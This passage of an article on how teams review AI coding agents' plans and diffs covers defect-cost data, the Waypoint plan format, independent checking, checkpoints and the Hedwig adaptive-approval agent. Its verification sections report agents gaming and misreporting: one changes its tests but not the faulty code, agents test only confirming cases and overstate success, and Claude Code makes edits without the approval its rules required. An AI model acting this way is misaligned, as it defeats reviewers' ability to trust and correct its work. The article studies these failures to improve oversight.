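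Other people repeated the number with less care. Many articles attribute it to a study by the "IBM Systems Sciences Institute", but the software consultant Hillel Wayne, quoted on Slashdot, says that study doesn't exist. Boehm did have data, though nobody can now check most of the original numbers. Menzies and colleagues examined a report on NASA projects that cited nine sources for the effect. Only Boehm's book contained real project data, and four of the others were made-up examples.

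Even where the hundredfold ratio is right, it compares fixing a mistake during design with fixing it in software that customers already use. A person who doesn't review an agent's plan can still find the mistake in the diff an hour later. Plan approval therefore saves only the extra work of correcting unreleased code instead of the plan.

### What 171 later projects showed

Menzies and colleagues examined whether defects took more work to fix the later they were found, using 171 projects from 2006 to 2014 that included banking systems, consumer applications and medical devices. The teams used the Team Software Process, a group version of the Personal Software Process, so they had logged their working time and the stages at which they introduced and removed each defect.

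To estimate the cost of a defect, the researchers divided the time spent on a review or test, including repairs, by the number of defects it removed. The result therefore includes the time spent searching. These are the median costs in minutes:

| Stage at which the team removed the defect | Mistakes in requirements | Mistakes in design |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements review | 13 | – |
| Design review | 10 | 11 |
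| Design inspection | 9 | 8 |
| Code review | – | 10 |
| Code inspection | 13 | 9 |
| Unit test | 10 | 11 |
| Integration test | 33 | 17 |
| System test | 24 | 13 |
| Acceptance test | – | 14 |

No difference within either column was statistically significant. The only significant increase was for project planning mistakes, which took 8 minutes to fix in requirements review and 24 in unit testing. The slowest repairs did not take dramatically longer in later stages either. One design mistake in ten took at least 37 minutes to fix in design review, 75 in integration testing and 44 in acceptance testing.

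The design and code rows are the important ones for somebody choosing between reading a plan and reading a diff. Finding and fixing a design mistake took 8 to 11 minutes in the design and 9 or 10 in the code, so catching it earlier typically saved almost no time.

Timing may still matter. The effort needed for fixes varied so much that the study could have missed a doubling, and both columns are highest at integration testing, when the team combines the parts of the program. The records also stop at delivery, so they cannot be used to test the claim about software in use. Menzies and colleagues reply that Boehm's charts rise steeply before delivery too, while their own data do not. This is a good answer to the charts, but it does not settle what happens after release.

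The projects were also small, with a median of about 4,200 lines of code and six people. Boehm expected a flatter curve for such projects, so the two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to. Menzies and colleagues suggest that the effect may still occur in very large or complex systems.

Their method can also hide a few mistakes that take very long to fix. If a team spends three hours on one design mistake and a few minutes on each of nine typing errors, the method assigns all ten defects the same average time. Boehm and Basili estimate that 20 per cent of defects cause about 80 per cent of avoidable rework. They blame hasty requirements and designs that consider only the normal case. A Karakeep plan would have the second problem if it covered how to restore a bookmark but not what to do if the bookmark's list no longer exists.

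### Cheap rewriting and expensive reading

Agents weaken the classic argument that correcting a plan saves work, because they can carry out a whole plan in about 20 minutes, as they did in Felder and colleagues' experiment. If an agent builds Karakeep's Trash feature around a separate table and the reviewer would prefer a date on each bookmark, the reviewer can ask for a new version and do something else in the meantime. A developer who had written the feature by hand might need days to make the same change.

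Somebody still has to discover that the first version is wrong, and how long this takes depends on the mistake. If the agent has built nightly backups, anyone who opens the app can see that it has no Trash page. ACCU's *Increase in defect fixing costs with distance from original mistake*, a sceptical article about the classic claim, points out that people may be unwilling to read a requirements document but willing to try the software, so finding a mistake early can take more work than finding it late. The separate table is harder to discover by trying the app, because everything may work. The reviewer would have to read the code that stores deleted bookmarks.

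Reading code has not become easier in the same way. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders. Only 26 per cent were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones, and 45 per cent called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey.

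*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) provides better evidence, drawn from the records of Jellyfish, a company whose software tracks the work of engineering teams. Chen and Stratton compared how each firm changed after adopting coding agents with how firms that had not yet adopted them, or never did, changed over the same period.

They revised the paper in November 2026. According to Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, the new version covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms from January 2021 to August 2026. After a firm adopted agents, its work changed as follows:

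| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Time from submitting a pull request to approval | +56.1% |
| Time waiting for a reviewer | +59.9% |
| Time in active review | +58.5% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |
| Tickets completed | +13.7% (borderline significance) |

The August version found 30 per cent more code but no significant rise in completed tickets. It ruled out a rise in tickets of more than 12 per cent. The November estimate is slightly above that limit, so agents may have increased finished work. In both versions, code increased much more than completed tickets. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a study of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, found a similar pattern. AI tools raised the number of commits by 180 per cent, projects by 50 per cent and releases by about 30 per cent.

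Chen and Stratton attribute the gap to code review. Reviews took longer after firms adopted agents, and a larger share of changes needed revision. They estimate that labour spent on coding fell by 22.7 per cent, while labour spent on reviewing rose by 43.4 per cent. Bug reports per developer did not change significantly. Woodruff had written two days earlier that most teams respond to the increased volume of code by approving it without properly reviewing it, but withdrew the claim after reading the paper.

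Firms did not adopt agents at random, so these changes may have other causes. A firm that bought agents because it was about to build a large new product would have produced more code and needed more reviews anyway. Chen and Stratton argue that the timing of adoption depended largely on how long security checks, legal approval and trials took, which should have little to do with a firm's growth. This is plausible, but they cannot prove it. Woodruff adds that firms paying to track their engineering work may be more disciplined than most, and that counts of bug reports do not measure serious failures.

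The time in active review probably includes pauses, because GitHub records when people comment and approve, not how long they spend reading. Chen and Stratton also did not study plan approval, and some of the revisions may have corrected slips in the code rather than mistakes that would have been visible in a plan.

The data suggest why plan review doesn't simply avoid the bottleneck. In 82.8 per cent of reviews, the reviewer already knew the code. People who know the code are also the most likely to notice a false premise in a plan, so reviewing plans would take time they could use to review diffs.

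### Mistakes that a rerun cannot undo

An agent can replace bad code in minutes, but it may be unable to reverse what that code has already done:

- Deleted data. If the cleanup code erases bookmarks after 30 days and the company had promised to keep them for a year, correcting the number does not bring them back. Only a backup can.
- Migrations. A migration changes how a database stores existing records. Suppose one moves deleted bookmarks into a separate table and drops the record of which lists they were on. A better migration can preserve this information for other bookmarks but cannot recreate what is gone.
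- Published interfaces. If other people's programs can delete Karakeep bookmarks through a command, and a release changes what the command does, their authors may adapt to the new behaviour. Changing it back then breaks their programs a second time.

In these cases, something like the classic cost increase can still occur. Menzies and colleagues think a similar exception is likely for the basic architecture of a large system, though they did not measure it. In their example, an aircraft carrier's overall design is too expensive to change late, but a team can keep revising the software for its radar displays.

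However, approving the plan doesn't make any of the three Karakeep mistakes permanent. The agent can still redo the code until it runs on real data or reaches users, so the diff reviewer and the tests have another chance to catch the mistake. Plan approval may be the last check only if the agent can reach real data while it works, and even then it cannot stop an agent that departs from its plan.

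### When plan review pays for itself

A simple calculation can compare the time spent on a plan with the time it is likely to save. Plan review pays for itself if

*T* < *p* × *d* × (*R* + *W*)

- *T* is the time a person spends reading and correcting the plan.
- *p* is the chance that the plan contains a mistake that would make the person discard the finished implementation.
- *d* is the share of such mistakes that the plan reviewer finds.
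- *R* is the time the person would spend reviewing the implementation before discarding it.
- *W* is the time the person would spend getting it redone, such as explaining the problem and supervising the agent.

The new implementation also needs a review, but so would a good first attempt, so that time does not count as a loss.

The values in this table are invented. In every row, the person spends 10 minutes on the plan and finds half of the serious mistakes. The last column shows how often plans would have to contain such a mistake for the review to save as much time as it takes.

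| Example | *R*, minutes | *W*, minutes | Break-even value of *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer rewrites the feature by hand in two working days | 40 | 960 | 2% |
| An agent rewrites it with some supervision | 40 | 20 | 33% |
| An agent rewrites it and needs no attention at all | 40 | 0 | 50% |
| The mistake is obvious when the person tries the app | 5 | 20 | 80% |
| The mistake reaches users and takes 20 hours to repair | 40 | 1,200 | 1.6% |

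When a person would have to rewrite the code by hand, reviewing the plan is worthwhile if at least one plan in 50 has a serious mistake. The threshold rises to one in three when an agent does the rewriting. Faster agents cannot raise it above 50 per cent in this example, because the person still wastes 40 minutes reading the wrong implementation. Only a quicker way to recognise a bad result, such as trying the app or running a good test, can raise it further.

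Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans they see, which is more than the 33 per cent in the second row. But many of those users are probably asking for small changes that the agent could have made just as easily after writing the code. Catching a mistake in the plan saves far less than *R* + *W* if the code would have needed only a small repair.

A quick look may save more time per minute spent than a careful reading. Suppose a two-minute review finds 20 per cent of the serious mistakes. In the second row's example, it saves as much time as it takes if 17 per cent of plans contain a serious mistake. Another eight minutes would raise the detection rate to 50 per cent, but would save at least as much time as they take only if 44 per cent or more of plans contained one. By the same reasoning, to make up for the roughly ten extra minutes that developers spent on each Waypoint review,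 the reviews would have to prevent one more discarded implementation for every six plans.

The formula leaves out some effects of reviewing a plan. Reviewers who know the plan may understand the diff faster, which would offset some of the time they spent on the plan. They may also make a good plan worse, as people did with the alarm plan in He and colleagues' experiment. Teams can time their reviews fairly easily, but to estimate *p* they would have to record why they discarded each implementation and whether the mistake was already in the plan.

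## Review designs that the evidence supports

When an agent builds the Trash feature for Karakeep, the team can review the plan, the diff or both. The best choice depends on how many errors each review catches and on whether approving the plan makes people read the diff less carefully.

### The arithmetic of two reviews

Suppose an agent makes 100 errors, 30 of which are visible in the plan. The plan reviewer finds half of those 30, and the diff reviewer finds 60 per cent of the errors that remain in the finished code. These numbers are only illustrative.

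| Reviews | Errors found in the plan | Errors found in the diff | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 15 | – | 85 |
| Diff only | – | 60 | 40 |
| Both | 15 | 51 | 34 |

Plan review alone leaves most of the errors because 70 of them do not exist when the plan is reviewed. Adding it to diff review removes six more errors than diff review alone, if the diff reviewer stays as careful. If *d* is the diff reviewer's detection rate after plan approval, the two reviews leave 85 × (1 − *d*) errors. This exceeds the 40 that diff review alone leaves when *d* is below about 53 per cent, so a drop of just over seven percentage points cancels the benefit of reviewing the plan.

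Some developers do rely on the plan in this way. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who regularly used agents at work. Five of them treated the plan as a faithful guide to what the agent had done, and one said "I just look at the plan". Another read and approved every line of code. Twelve of the 17 worked at the same large company as the researchers. Nobody measured which errors the developers missed, so the interviews don't show how far relying on the plan lowers the detection rate.

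The calculation assumes that the diff reviewer is equally good at finding every error. Vallespir and Nichols's records suggest otherwise, since code reviews found only about a quarter of the design mistakes still present. A diff reviewer working alone who finds 25 per cent of the plan's errors and 75 per cent of the others would still find 60 of the 100. But the two reviews together would leave about 29 errors instead of 34, because the plan reviewer catches errors that the diff reviewer would mostly miss.

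Plan review adds less if one person does both reviews and overlooks the same things twice. In the extreme case, that person would have found all 15 of the plan errors in the diff. The two reviews then leave 40 errors, the same as diff review alone, and any loss of attention makes the result worse. A team with enough people should therefore have someone other than the plan reviewer read the diff.

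The calculation also treats all errors as equally serious. If each plan error does three times as much harm as a coding error, the diff reviewer's rate can fall to 44 per cent before plan review does more harm than good. If each coding error does three times as much harm as a plan error, the rate can fall only to 57 per cent.

### Plans that direct the reader's attention

Felder and colleagues designed Waypoint's plans for people who will not read everything. The agent writes the plan as a text file in the project's repository, where it remains after the session ends. It has five main parts:

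- Scope. The plan opens with the expected result and a list of what it excludes. The agent also names the code, documents and outside systems it inspected and those it could not reach.
- Assumptions. The agent marks each important assumption with its source. If the source is code, the agent names the file. If nothing in the codebase supports the assumption, the agent must either link it to a later check or state what will happen if it is false.
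- Decisions. For unusual or important choices, the agent gives its reason and the alternatives it rejected. It can flag a decision that departs from the request or from the project's conventions, or one that affects security or a public interface.
- Acceptance criteria. Each phase of the work ends with yes-or-no criteria. The agent names the command that will decide each one and the expected result, or marks the criterion for a person to judge. It may not tick off a person's criteria itself.
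- Implementation detail. Lists of edits, commands and code go into sections that stay closed until a reader opens them. The agent that carries out the plan still receives all of it.

Part of a Karakeep plan in this style might look like this (a constructed example):

- Excluded: a Trash for anything other than bookmarks, and a cleanup interval that users can set.
- Not inspected: the app's scheduled jobs.
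- Assumption 1: nothing else in the app deletes a trashed bookmark's tags. Source: none. If false, restored bookmarks lose their tags.
- Decision 1: mark deleted bookmarks with a date. Rejected: a separate table, because restoration would have to rebuild each bookmark's lists and tags.
- Decision 2: erase bookmarks after 30 days in Trash. Rejected: keep them until the user deletes them. Flag: destroys user data.
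- Criterion 1: a bookmark restored after a week has the same tags as before. Check: an automated test that also runs the scheduled jobs.

A reader who does not know that a nightly job deletes unused tags now has two reasons to ask whether any scheduled job affects them. The agent has not looked at the scheduled jobs, and it has no source for its assumption about tags.

Reviewers can comment, add criteria, edit the text, and reject an assumption or decision. Waypoint treats anything they do not reject as accepted, because Felder and colleagues worried that requiring many confirmations in a row would encourage reviewers to click automatically. The drawback is that a reviewer can accept an assumption without reading it.

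The format seems to change what people ask for. In the 16 Waypoint sessions, developers made 15 requests about what the software should do and 7 about how the plan was presented. In the agents' own plan modes, they made 7 requests of the first kind and 12 of the second. Developers also rated their ability to judge a plan's assumptions higher with Waypoint, at 3.8 out of 5 compared with 3.1. But the researchers did not plant any errors in the plans, so the study doesn't show whether developers found more errors with Waypoint. *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* also showed that people's opinions of a plan are a poor guide to its quality.

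Research on other kinds of AI advice gives some support for marking sources. Felder and colleagues cite experiments in which explanations made people more likely to accept AI recommendations, right or wrong, while sources could help people judge when to rely on the advice. A plan with a persuasive argument for each step may therefore be worse than one that shows the reader where to check. The agent also writes the source labels, so a reviewer should check a few of them by opening the files they name.

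Waypoint reviews took longer than ordinary ones, so the format is hard to justify for a small fix. Fourteen of the 16 developers said Waypoint made them more confident about large or risky changes than ordinary plan mode did. One said they would use it for a new feature but not for a small bug fix. A team could also put the same headings into its agent's standing instructions without installing Waypoint, though nobody has tested that version.

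### Checking the code against the plan

Someone who reads a 2,000-line diff is unlikely to remember every commitment in the plan. Numbering the commitments makes it easier to check the diff against them. Each commitment keeps its number when the plan changes, and the plan names the test or person that will check it. When the agent finishes, it returns the evidence for each commitment and lists any departures from the plan, with its reasons. If commitment 4 is the Undo message and the agent has left it out, the reviewer sees no evidence beside number 4.

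A fixed list also prevents missing results from going unnoticed. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes a healthcare practice's software platform that coding agents built for an operator without formal software engineering training. The operator could not review the code herself. She approved or revised each proposed approach, a separate agent reviewed the changes, and she tried them on a private copy of the platform before deciding whether to release them.

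Several of the checks in this system failed without anyone noticing at first. One report's pass rate included only checks that had returned a result, so checks that never ran were left out of the total. Some monitors confirmed that parts of a backup process had run, but not that a usable backup existed. Another monitor classified a long-running job as a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the platform.

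The operator learned not to trust a test just because it passed, so she had agents recreate a fault to see whether the test would fail. For Karakeep, this would mean removing the condition that hides trashed bookmarks from search and running the search test again. A test with a mock search engine that always returns an empty list would still pass, showing that it can't detect the fault. This check takes little effort, but the evidence for it comes from one operator and one platform, with no comparison group.

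The evidence for numbered commitments is better, because agents kept a larger share of their commitments when they worked from Waypoint plans, though the numbering may not have been the reason. Nobody has tested lists of departures from the plan. In *AgentSWE*, agents' admissions of failure were much more reliable than their claims of success, so a departure that an agent lists probably happened, but an empty list is only weak evidence that the agent followed the plan.

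Something other than the agent that wrote the code should therefore do the comparison. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examined 249 runs in which agents finished an engineering calculation that then failed an independent test. In 71 of them (28.5 per cent), the agent's code and the calculations it used to check the code shared a mistake or unverified assumption. In another case, an agent changed its tests but not the faulty code. The new tests passed, but the code failed three of the five independent checks.

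Writing more tests may not help if they all rest on the same assumption. *VerifierBench* (2026) calls this "confirmatory self-testing". It examined 16 programs that agents had written to judge other agents' solutions. Each program imposed a condition that the task did not justify. In eight cases, the agent had tested its program only with solutions that met that condition, so the tests could not reveal the problem. A Karakeep agent that assumes nothing else deletes tags might write ten tests of restoration without running the nightly job.

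A team can make the check more independent in several ways:

- The cheapest is to start a new session of the same model, without the conversation that led to the code. The operator in Ferris and Bonilla's case did this, though they warn that agents built on the same family of models may have the same blind spots.
- A model from another company may make different mistakes. It also avoids a bias that *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes, in which models rate their own output more favourably than people do.
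- A person can approve the tests before the agent writes the code. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) proposes a "Verification Contract", a document in which a person settles what evidence a change needs before release. This takes more of the person's time, but the agent can no longer choose the standard for its own work.

None of these methods can show whether the approved requirements are right. An independent checker working from the plan would confirm that the 30-day cleanup works as approved, even if the cleanup breaks a promise to users.

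The approval may also go out of date during the work. Felder and colleagues recommend asking for approval again when the scope, assumptions or evidence change. If the Karakeep agent discovers that search keeps its own copies of bookmarks, it could record a small technical adjustment as a departure from the plan and continue. If it wants to change how search works for every bookmark, it should stop and ask, because the approved plan didn't cover that. The proposed rule is untested, and its success depends on the threshold for asking. An agent that asks about every adjustment would bring back the stream of prompts that people approve without reading.

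### Diffs that people can read

Some experienced developers limit the size of the diff before the agent starts. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) finds that the programmers Ronacher and Hashimoto deliberately keep their agents' tasks small enough to review. Many of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed also divided work into pieces they could test separately. They wanted each change to touch only a few files and the agent to make fewer decisions without enough context.

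An agent could deliver the Trash in four slices: deletion and restoration, hiding trashed bookmarks, the Trash page with its Undo message, and the 30-day cleanup. Each slice should leave the app working. Whoever reviews the cleanup also needs to see the restoration code, because there may be a race condition between the two.

Software can divide a large change after an agent has produced it. *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for this called RucTangle. An agent sorts the changes into groups by purpose and proposes an order. RucTangle then applies the groups one at a time and checks that the project's tests can still load, although they need not pass. If the tests can't load, it tries a different order, then has the agent regroup the changes, and finally merges neighbouring groups until the code runs.

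Every version that RucTangle produced from 131 agent-written changes could run. Four other methods produced at least one version that could not run in 21 to 37 per cent of their results. Jiang and colleagues also gave agents 453 changes that had broken existing tests and asked them to fix the faults. When the agents had RucTangle's divided history, the success rate rose from 26.9 to 31.3 per cent for one model and from 30.8 to 36.0 per cent for another. The agents could also see which piece RucTangle had identified as the probable cause of the fault, so some of the improvement may have come from that hint.

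This shows that dividing changes can help agents repair code, but not that it helps people find errors. The evidence from human reviewers is mixed. Jiang and colleagues cite a controlled study by Tao and Kim in which people answered questions about a change more accurately when it was divided into separate groups. Di Biase and colleagues found that people did not detect more errors, though the changes they tested were small. Dividing an agent's work takes little effort and probably makes it easier to understand, but it may not help reviewers find more errors.

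Reviewers should also read the riskiest files first, while they are most attentive. One of the two bugs in the file-order experiment was much easier to find in the first file than in the last. Rahman and colleagues suggest that review tools could order files by risk or group those that depend on each other. In their earlier survey, 64 per cent of developers worried that alphabetical order might make them miss bugs. But putting risky files first means other files have to go last, and nobody has shown that people find more bugs overall this way.

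Tools also need a sensible measure of risk. Rahman and colleagues cite a study in which sorting files by the size of the change moved error-prone files toward the front. In the Karakeep diff, sorting by size would put the three-line cleanup near the end. But the agent has already flagged the 30-day decision as destructive in its plan, and a tool could use that flag to put the cleanup code first.

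A record of which files reviewers have read would show gaps that are not visible from the comments alone. Rahman and colleagues propose marking each file as opened, reviewed, commented on or untouched, with a warning when all the comments are in a few files. This would be especially useful when two people share a review. The record cannot prove that anyone understood a file, and people may tick boxes just to finish. An AI reviewer's action log can provide a similar record of the files it opened, which is more reliable than its own statement that it read everything.

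To keep regular reviewers alert, Yu and colleagues suggest rotating the people who review agents' code and having a second person inspect some changes after a long run of approvals. No one has tested either idea on agents' code. Rotation also has a drawback, since Paul and colleagues found that reviewers who knew a file's history were more likely to catch security defects in it. A team should rotate reviews among people who know that part of the program. It could test attention more directly by planting an occasional error, but it would have to remove the error before release.

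### Checkpoints during long tasks

If an agent works for hours, checking its work only at the end can waste much of that time. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, tried to calculate the best moments for a person to step in. They first watched eight people use agents for tasks such as booking travel and editing images. When the result was wrong, people usually searched from the beginning for the first mistake, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while the agent redid everything from there. Seven of the eight disliked having to wait until the end to check.

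Zhou and colleagues turned this pattern into a formula. Suppose the user has confirmed that everything up to step *i* is correct, and the agent will next stop for a check after step *j*. The expected time to finish the task is

*T*(*i*, *j*) = *c* + *P*₀ × *V*(*j*) + Σ *P*ₘ × (*D* + *F* + *R* + *V*(*m* − 1))

- *c* is the time the user needs to check the result at step *j*.
- *P*₀ is the chance that the agent has made no mistake since step *i*.
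- *P*ₘ is the chance that its first mistake was at step *m*. The sum covers every step from *i* + 1 to *j*.
- *D* is the time the user needs to find the mistake, *F* the time to explain the correction, and *R* the time the agent needs to redo the steps from *m* to *j*.
- *V*(*k*) is the shortest expected time to finish once the user has confirmed step *k*.

Frequent checks increase the total time spent on *c*, while infrequent ones increase *D* and *R*. A program starts at the last step and works backwards, choosing the next checkpoint that gives the lowest *T* for each possible starting point. Checks need to be more frequent when steps are unreliable. An agent that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time has a 35 per cent chance of completing ten steps without a mistake.

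In a test of the schedule, 48 people supervised a simulated agent that filled shopping carts, edited images and played a cooking game. The tasks had 8 to 16 steps. Each person did each kind of task twice, once with the calculated checkpoints and once with a single check at the end. The agent's mistakes were in the same position both times.

Checkpoints reduced the average time per task from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.5 per cent, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred them. They cut task time by about 29 per cent when the agent made its mistake early and by 2 per cent when the mistake came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5 per cent when the mistake came late. This gives some support to plan review, which is the earliest checkpoint, though these participants were checking completed steps rather than a plan.

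The savings would probably be smaller with a good coding agent. Every trial in the main comparison contained a mistake, and when an agent makes no mistakes, checkpoints just add time. The agent's work also took up 78 per cent of the total time, and a developer can do something else while it runs. The formula also assumes that people who check a result can tell whether it is right, but in the earlier observations people missed an error in 5 of 40 trials.

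To use the formula for the Karakeep Trash, a team would need success rates for each step, which it is unlikely to have. The team can still apply the main idea by checking early, before the agent builds on a possible mistake. A good time would be after the agent has finished deletion and restoration but before it copies the approach to every view and the search function.

Zhou and colleagues' formula counts only time. They suggest that future versions include other costs and require a checkpoint before high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent seems. A 1 per cent chance of a mistake may be acceptable when redoing the step takes 20 seconds, but not when the step erases thousands of users' bookmarks.

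### Letting the agent adjust how often it asks

Shukla and colleagues built Hedwig, a coding agent that uses a developer's past decisions to learn when to ask for approval. The software around the model enforces hard constraints, such as a ban on editing files in a certain folder, so the model cannot override them. Hedwig adds softer guidance, such as a preference for reusing existing code, to the model's instructions when it seems relevant.

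For actions that the hard constraints allow, a small statistical model calculates a score from 13 features, including the size and type of the change, earlier approvals and refusals, whether security is involved, and the AI model's stated confidence. In the published demonstration, Hedwig proceeded silently above a score of 0.90 and asked the developer below 0.20. Between those scores, it went ahead but listed the action in a summary for later inspection. After a developer refuses several changes to one file, Hedwig asks more often about similar changes. The developer can also withdraw trust from one area without resetting the rest.

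Shukla and colleagues compared Hedwig with Claude Code on two small programming tasks with 11 edits in total. They trained Hedwig on invented decisions by a cautious and a permissive developer, and gave Claude Code the same preferences as written rules. Another AI model judged which edits needed approval:

| Developer | Edits that needed approval | Hedwig's requests | Claude Code's requests |
|---|---|---|---|
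| Cautious | 4 | 6, including all 4 | 2, both needed |
| Permissive | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Hedwig caught two changes that Claude Code made without asking, even though its written rules required approval for them. It also interrupted the permissive developer four times unnecessarily. Each result comes from a single run, and no real developers took part, so the results demonstrate adjustable autonomy more than they test whether it works.

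Learning from approvals also carries a risk. If a developer approves changes without reading them, Hedwig will learn that such changes are safe and ask about them less often. Most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command, and an agent shouldn't learn from approvals like those. In a separate demonstration with three invented developers, training also led Hedwig to give the AI model's stated confidence more weight for all three, which is risky because agents often claim too much.

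Hedwig does not yet account for whether an action can be undone. Until it does, a team should put irreversible actions under hard constraints and let the agent learn only about work that is easy to repair.

### Matching the checks to the risk

No team can run all of these checks on every change. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that AI reviewers should approve most changes, leaving people to decide on high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) also recommends basing review on risk. For a high-risk change, it suggests independent automated analysis, tests by both people and machines, review by the code's owners, and a canary release, which goes to a small share of users first. Both papers offer arguments rather than test results, but they agree that people should spend most of their time where a mistake would do the most harm.

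A team should judge risk by what a mistake could do and whether anyone could undo it. One ticket can contain work at every level. In the Karakeep Trash, a badly worded button is easy to fix, and a trashed bookmark that reappears in search is a nuisance but still exists. A cleanup that erases the wrong bookmarks may destroy them for good. The team can therefore approve the feature as a whole but check its parts differently:

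| Check | Low risk: wording and layout of the Trash page | Ordinary: hiding and restoring bookmarks | Irreversible: 30-day cleanup and permanent deletion | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan review | A quick look | Assumptions with sources, decisions with alternatives | The same, plus somebody who knows what users were promised | Tested with coding agents, but only as part of Waypoint |
| Numbered commitments | Not needed | A test or a named person for each | The same, plus proof that each test can fail | Commitments tested as part of Waypoint; proof that tests can fail rests on one case study |
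| Independent check | Existing automated tests | A new agent session, preferably with another model | The same, plus tests that a person approves before coding | Studies of agents show that self-checks fail; the remedies are largely untested |
| Diff review | Try the page and skim the code | Read it in slices | Read every line first, together with the restoration code | Analogy with human code review; slices tested on agents' repairs only |
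| Record of files read | Not needed | Yes | Yes | Untested proposal |
| Checkpoint during the work | Not needed | Before the agent extends its approach to every view | Before the cleanup first runs on real data | Tested with a simulated agent on other tasks |
| Renewed approval | Not needed | If scope or an important assumption changes | The same, plus any change to what the cleanup erases | Untested proposal |
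| Hard limits | No access to real data | No access to real data | The same, plus a backup and a trial run that lists what it would erase | Used in one case study; Hedwig's enforced rules have had only a small demonstration |
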